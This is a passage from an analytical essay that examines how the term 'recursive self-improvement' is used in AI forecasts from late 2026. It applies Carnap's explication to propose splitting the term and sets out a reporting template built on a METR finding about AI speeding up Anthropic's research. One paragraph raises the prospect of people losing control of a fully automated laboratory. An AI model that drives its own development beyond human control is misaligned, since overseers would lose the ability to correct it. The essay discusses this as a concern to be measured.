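If the new sentence contains another disputed word, one repeats the test with that word. The test can fail for very basic concepts, such as "good", because the language may have no other words for the same thing. Recursive self-improvement is not that basic, since everyone who uses the term can explain what they mean by it in other words.

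In November, for example, Linch (2026) wrote in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that we are in the "early-to-middle stages" of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic had written in June that "We are not there yet". Part of this dispute is about words. Both say that AI already speeds up the development of better AI, and Linch would presumably accept Anthropic's point that no model builds its successor alone. But Linch also calls the acceleration "runaway", while Anthropic says that full recursive self-improvement is not inevitable, and they could disagree about that whatever words they used.

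### Three forecasts from November 2026

Mowshowitz, Salvaggio and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published their views within a week of each other. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that AI as good as the best human AI researchers is a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months. He expects AI that matches the best experts in every field soon afterwards, by 2030 and plausibly in 2027. Salvaggio quoted the forecast but left out the couple of years, which made Patel sound much more certain of an early date.

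Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". If nobody slows development down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to it by the end of 2028. Salvaggio makes a different kind of claim, arguing that better results on tasks with checkable answers do not show that models are gaining the other abilities they would need to improve themselves.

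**Patel and Mowshowitz** disagree less than they seem to. Patel writes about superintelligence by 2030 and Mowshowitz about superintelligence in 2027. But Mowshowitz uses the word even for AI that can only take over AI research, while Patel means AI that matches the best experts in every field. If we ban "superintelligence" as well, we can see that both expect AI to match the best AI researchers within about two years, and other experts soon after that. They differ modestly, if at all, in how likely they think this is in 2027. The relevant observation would be whether a leading company's research could continue at full speed without its researchers by the end of that year.

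One such observation would do little to settle which of two forecasters is right if both allow for either outcome. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports a clearer difference between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Suppose we initially consider the two equally credible and take Kokotajlo's figure as exactly 50%. If this happens, the odds become 50 to 20 in Kokotajlo's favour, and our confidence in him should rise from 50% to about 71%. If it doesn't, the odds become 80 to 50 in Erdil's favour, and our confidence in Kokotajlo should fall to about 38%.

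**Patel and Salvaggio** disagree about more, though both accept that AI has improved most where a program can check the answers. Patel thinks such improvement is nearly enough for AI research, because laboratories mainly want methods that measurably work and don't need new theories. He points out that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, without showing that it can ask profound questions. Salvaggio cites the failed NeurIPS papers as evidence that agents cannot choose hypotheses well or recognise when to start again.

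*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) lists measures of general progress that a program could check, including pretraining loss, how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 can work out general relativity. One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that choosing a measure that models can't game, and producing the data to improve on it, is most of the work. Patel answered with a study of pretraining from 2019 to 2026, in which better data explained more of the progress than better architectures. The data had improved mainly through filtering and generating synthetic text, which machine learning researchers can do without expertise in other fields. This is a reasonable answer about data, but it doesn't show that agents would notice when a measure had stopped tracking what people wanted, as pretraining loss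 did with OpenAI's o1.

A better version of the NeurIPS experiment could test this. Researchers would grade papers by agents and by leading human researchers on the same unpublished questions, without knowing who wrote them. If the agents' papers were still much worse at the end of 2028, Salvaggio would be right that models lack research judgement. But his argument also depends on the claim that self-improvement requires such judgement. If the agents kept failing while a company's models improved faster and faster with hardly any human help, that claim would be wrong, even though the models did lack research judgement.

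**Mowshowitz and Salvaggio** read the same METR report differently. Mowshowitz sees an acceleration with no clear bottleneck ahead, while Salvaggio stresses that the benchmarks behind it favour checkable tasks. Suppose Anthropic's models used to gain 15 points a year on the company's index and now gain 30. If they gain 45 a year by late 2027, with no extra growth in staff or compute, and also improve faster at work that only people can grade, that would support Mowshowitz. If the faster gains appear only on the index, Salvaggio's objection stands. If the pace stays at 30, Mowshowitz would have been wrong to expect further acceleration, but we still wouldn't know whether a lack of judgement was the reason.

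None of these observations requires anyone to decide what "recursive self-improvement" means.

### Keep the term, narrow it, split it or drop it

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap developed a method for replacing vague concepts, which he called *explication*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his description of it as turning "a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one". One first explains informally which use of the old concept matters and for what purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* gives his four criteria for the replacement:

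- **Similarity.** It should keep many of the old concept's intended uses, though not all of them. Biologists stopped counting whales as fish, although the everyday word had included them.
- **Exactness.** It should have clear rules of use. "Warm" became "warmer than" and then a temperature in degrees.
- **Fruitfulness.** It should help people to state general laws or connect with established theories.
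- **Simplicity.** It should be as simple as the other three criteria allow.

Several replacements can coexist for different purposes, and Carnap did not think there was a single correct one. The table applies his criteria to four proposals for "recursive self-improvement".

| Proposal | Similarity to present use | Exactness | Fruitfulness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it broad | High | Low, because it sets no minimum contribution | Low, because it covers every leading laboratory | High |
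| Reserve it for a narrow sense | Partial | Fair, once someone defines "autonomous" | Good for questions about human control, poor for pace | High |
| Split it | High | Depends on the parts | Good for both | Lower |
| Drop it for "self-sustaining acceleration" | Partial | High | Good for pace, poor for human control | Fair |

The broad sense is still useful as the name of a subject. Genewein and colleagues explain that "self" means only that the process refers back to itself, and that "auto-improvement" would do equally well. They can still be specific under this broad term because they divide the process into three mechanisms: changes to an AI's code and design, better data, and specialised agents that work together.

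Reserving the term for a narrow sense is difficult because there are at least two to choose from. Lermen's definition requires an AI that understands and rewrites itself, while Anthropic's strict definition requires one that builds its successor. Either would leave us without a name for what laboratories do now. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, suggests "parallelized, AI-assisted language modeling", which is accurate but unlikely to catch on.

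Cunningham and colleagues keep "recursive self-improvement" in their title but dropped it from their technical vocabulary. Instead, they distinguish feedback loops, self-sustaining acceleration and an intelligence explosion, in which capabilities reach infinity in finite time. They also define "R&D automatability" as the point at which AI could autonomously make improvements at least as good as those human researchers make, at equal cost. A company could reach that point and still employ people, perhaps because regulations required it.

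Carnap did something similar with "confirmation". A scientist who says that evidence confirms a hypothesis may mean that it makes the hypothesis likely, or only that it makes it likelier than before. If "likely" means above 50%, evidence that raises a hypothesis's probability from 10% to 40% makes it likelier but not likely. Mixing up the two meanings had led to the absurd conclusion that every statement confirms every other. People can make a comparable mistake with "recursive self-improvement" by showing that AI contributes to AI research and concluding that progress will keep accelerating.

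The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that Carnap's method changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Carnap replied that the original problem often exists only because ordinary language is ambiguous. Strawson's objection has some force here. People could lose control of a fully automated laboratory even if its progress was slowing, so someone who asked about recursive self-improvement because they worried about losing control would learn little from hearing that there was no self-sustaining acceleration.

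For careful work, the best proposal is therefore to split the term and give separate names to any AI contribution, self-sustaining acceleration and an autonomous successor. Chalmers recommends much the same for disputed words, such as replacing "freedom" with "freedom₁" and "freedom₂". *Chalmers's Subscript Gambit, the Importance of Topics, and Lack of Control* objects that this assumes we control what our words mean. A researcher can write "recursive self-improvement₁" but can't stop a newspaper from leaving out the subscript. This is a good reason to use different words for the three meanings instead of adding numbers or adjectives to the old term.

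### Is a vague term good enough?

We can call a man bald without saying which lost hair made him so. Mowshowitz defends the term "recursive self-improvement" in a similar way. He accepts that it will not start at an exact moment, but thinks it useful to speak of a point after which it has clearly begun in earnest, with people less and less involved and progress set to keep accelerating.

This is a good defence for ordinary conversation, but it covers only vagueness, and "recursive self-improvement", unlike "bald", is also ambiguous. People who disagree about a borderline case of baldness are both judging how much hair someone has, while people who disagree about recursive self-improvement may be judging different things, such as how much work people still do and whether growth is speeding up.

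A vague term is also a poor trigger for obligations. If a government taxed bald men, it would have to define baldness, because every man with thinning hair would have a reason to argue that he wasn't bald. Laws usually replace "adult" with an age such as 18 for the same reason. People mature gradually, but their age is easy to check. Chalmers points out that a dispute about a word can matter a great deal when a law or contract depends on it, even if everyone agrees on the other facts.

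Exact wording alone is not enough to settle a dispute. Anthropic's threshold of double the normal pace is fairly clear, but METR's estimate was too uncertain to show whether the company had reached it.

Disputes over wording can also arise with "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which OpenAI's 2018 charter defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The term mattered in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, and in October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim to have reached AGI. The agreement settles who decides, but the panel still has to interpret "most" and "outperform".

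Today's models make that harder. Patel notes that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do his video editing. People can say that AGI has arrived or that it is years away, depending on which of these they consider more important. *RSI Is the New AGI* compares the two terms because both attract hype and, in its view, describe something distant. A closer similarity is that people began to announce or deny both before agreeing on what would count.

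### What a claim should specify

The following form is short enough for a press release. Its example is METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

| Item | What to specify | METR's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Self | Everything that belongs to the system that improves | Anthropic, including its staff, models and computers |
| Human share | The work that people still do | People choose most goals and judge most results. Claude led about 26% of model research in August, up from under 1% in February |
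| Level | Task, researcher, company, industry or economy | The company |
| Unit | The measure of progress | Mainly points on Anthropic's capabilities index, which covers well-specified tasks |
| Period | The dates of the progress | October 2025 to October 2026 |
| Baseline | The pace used for comparison | Anthropic's own pace from March 2024 to October 2025, including a slow stretch |
| Evidence of feedback | How AI's part was estimated, and whether each gain leads to a larger one | A guess that AI caused about 80% of the continuing acceleration, with much of the evidence redacted. No public estimate of whether the gains will keep growing |

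The last line is the weakest, and readers cannot tell that from a figure such as "twice as fast". Burtsev points out that even a steep curve of benchmark scores is not enough to fill it in. A company that cannot yet estimate the strength of its feedback should write "unknown" there. Readers would then know that the company had reported an acceleration, but that nobody had shown it to be self-sustaining.
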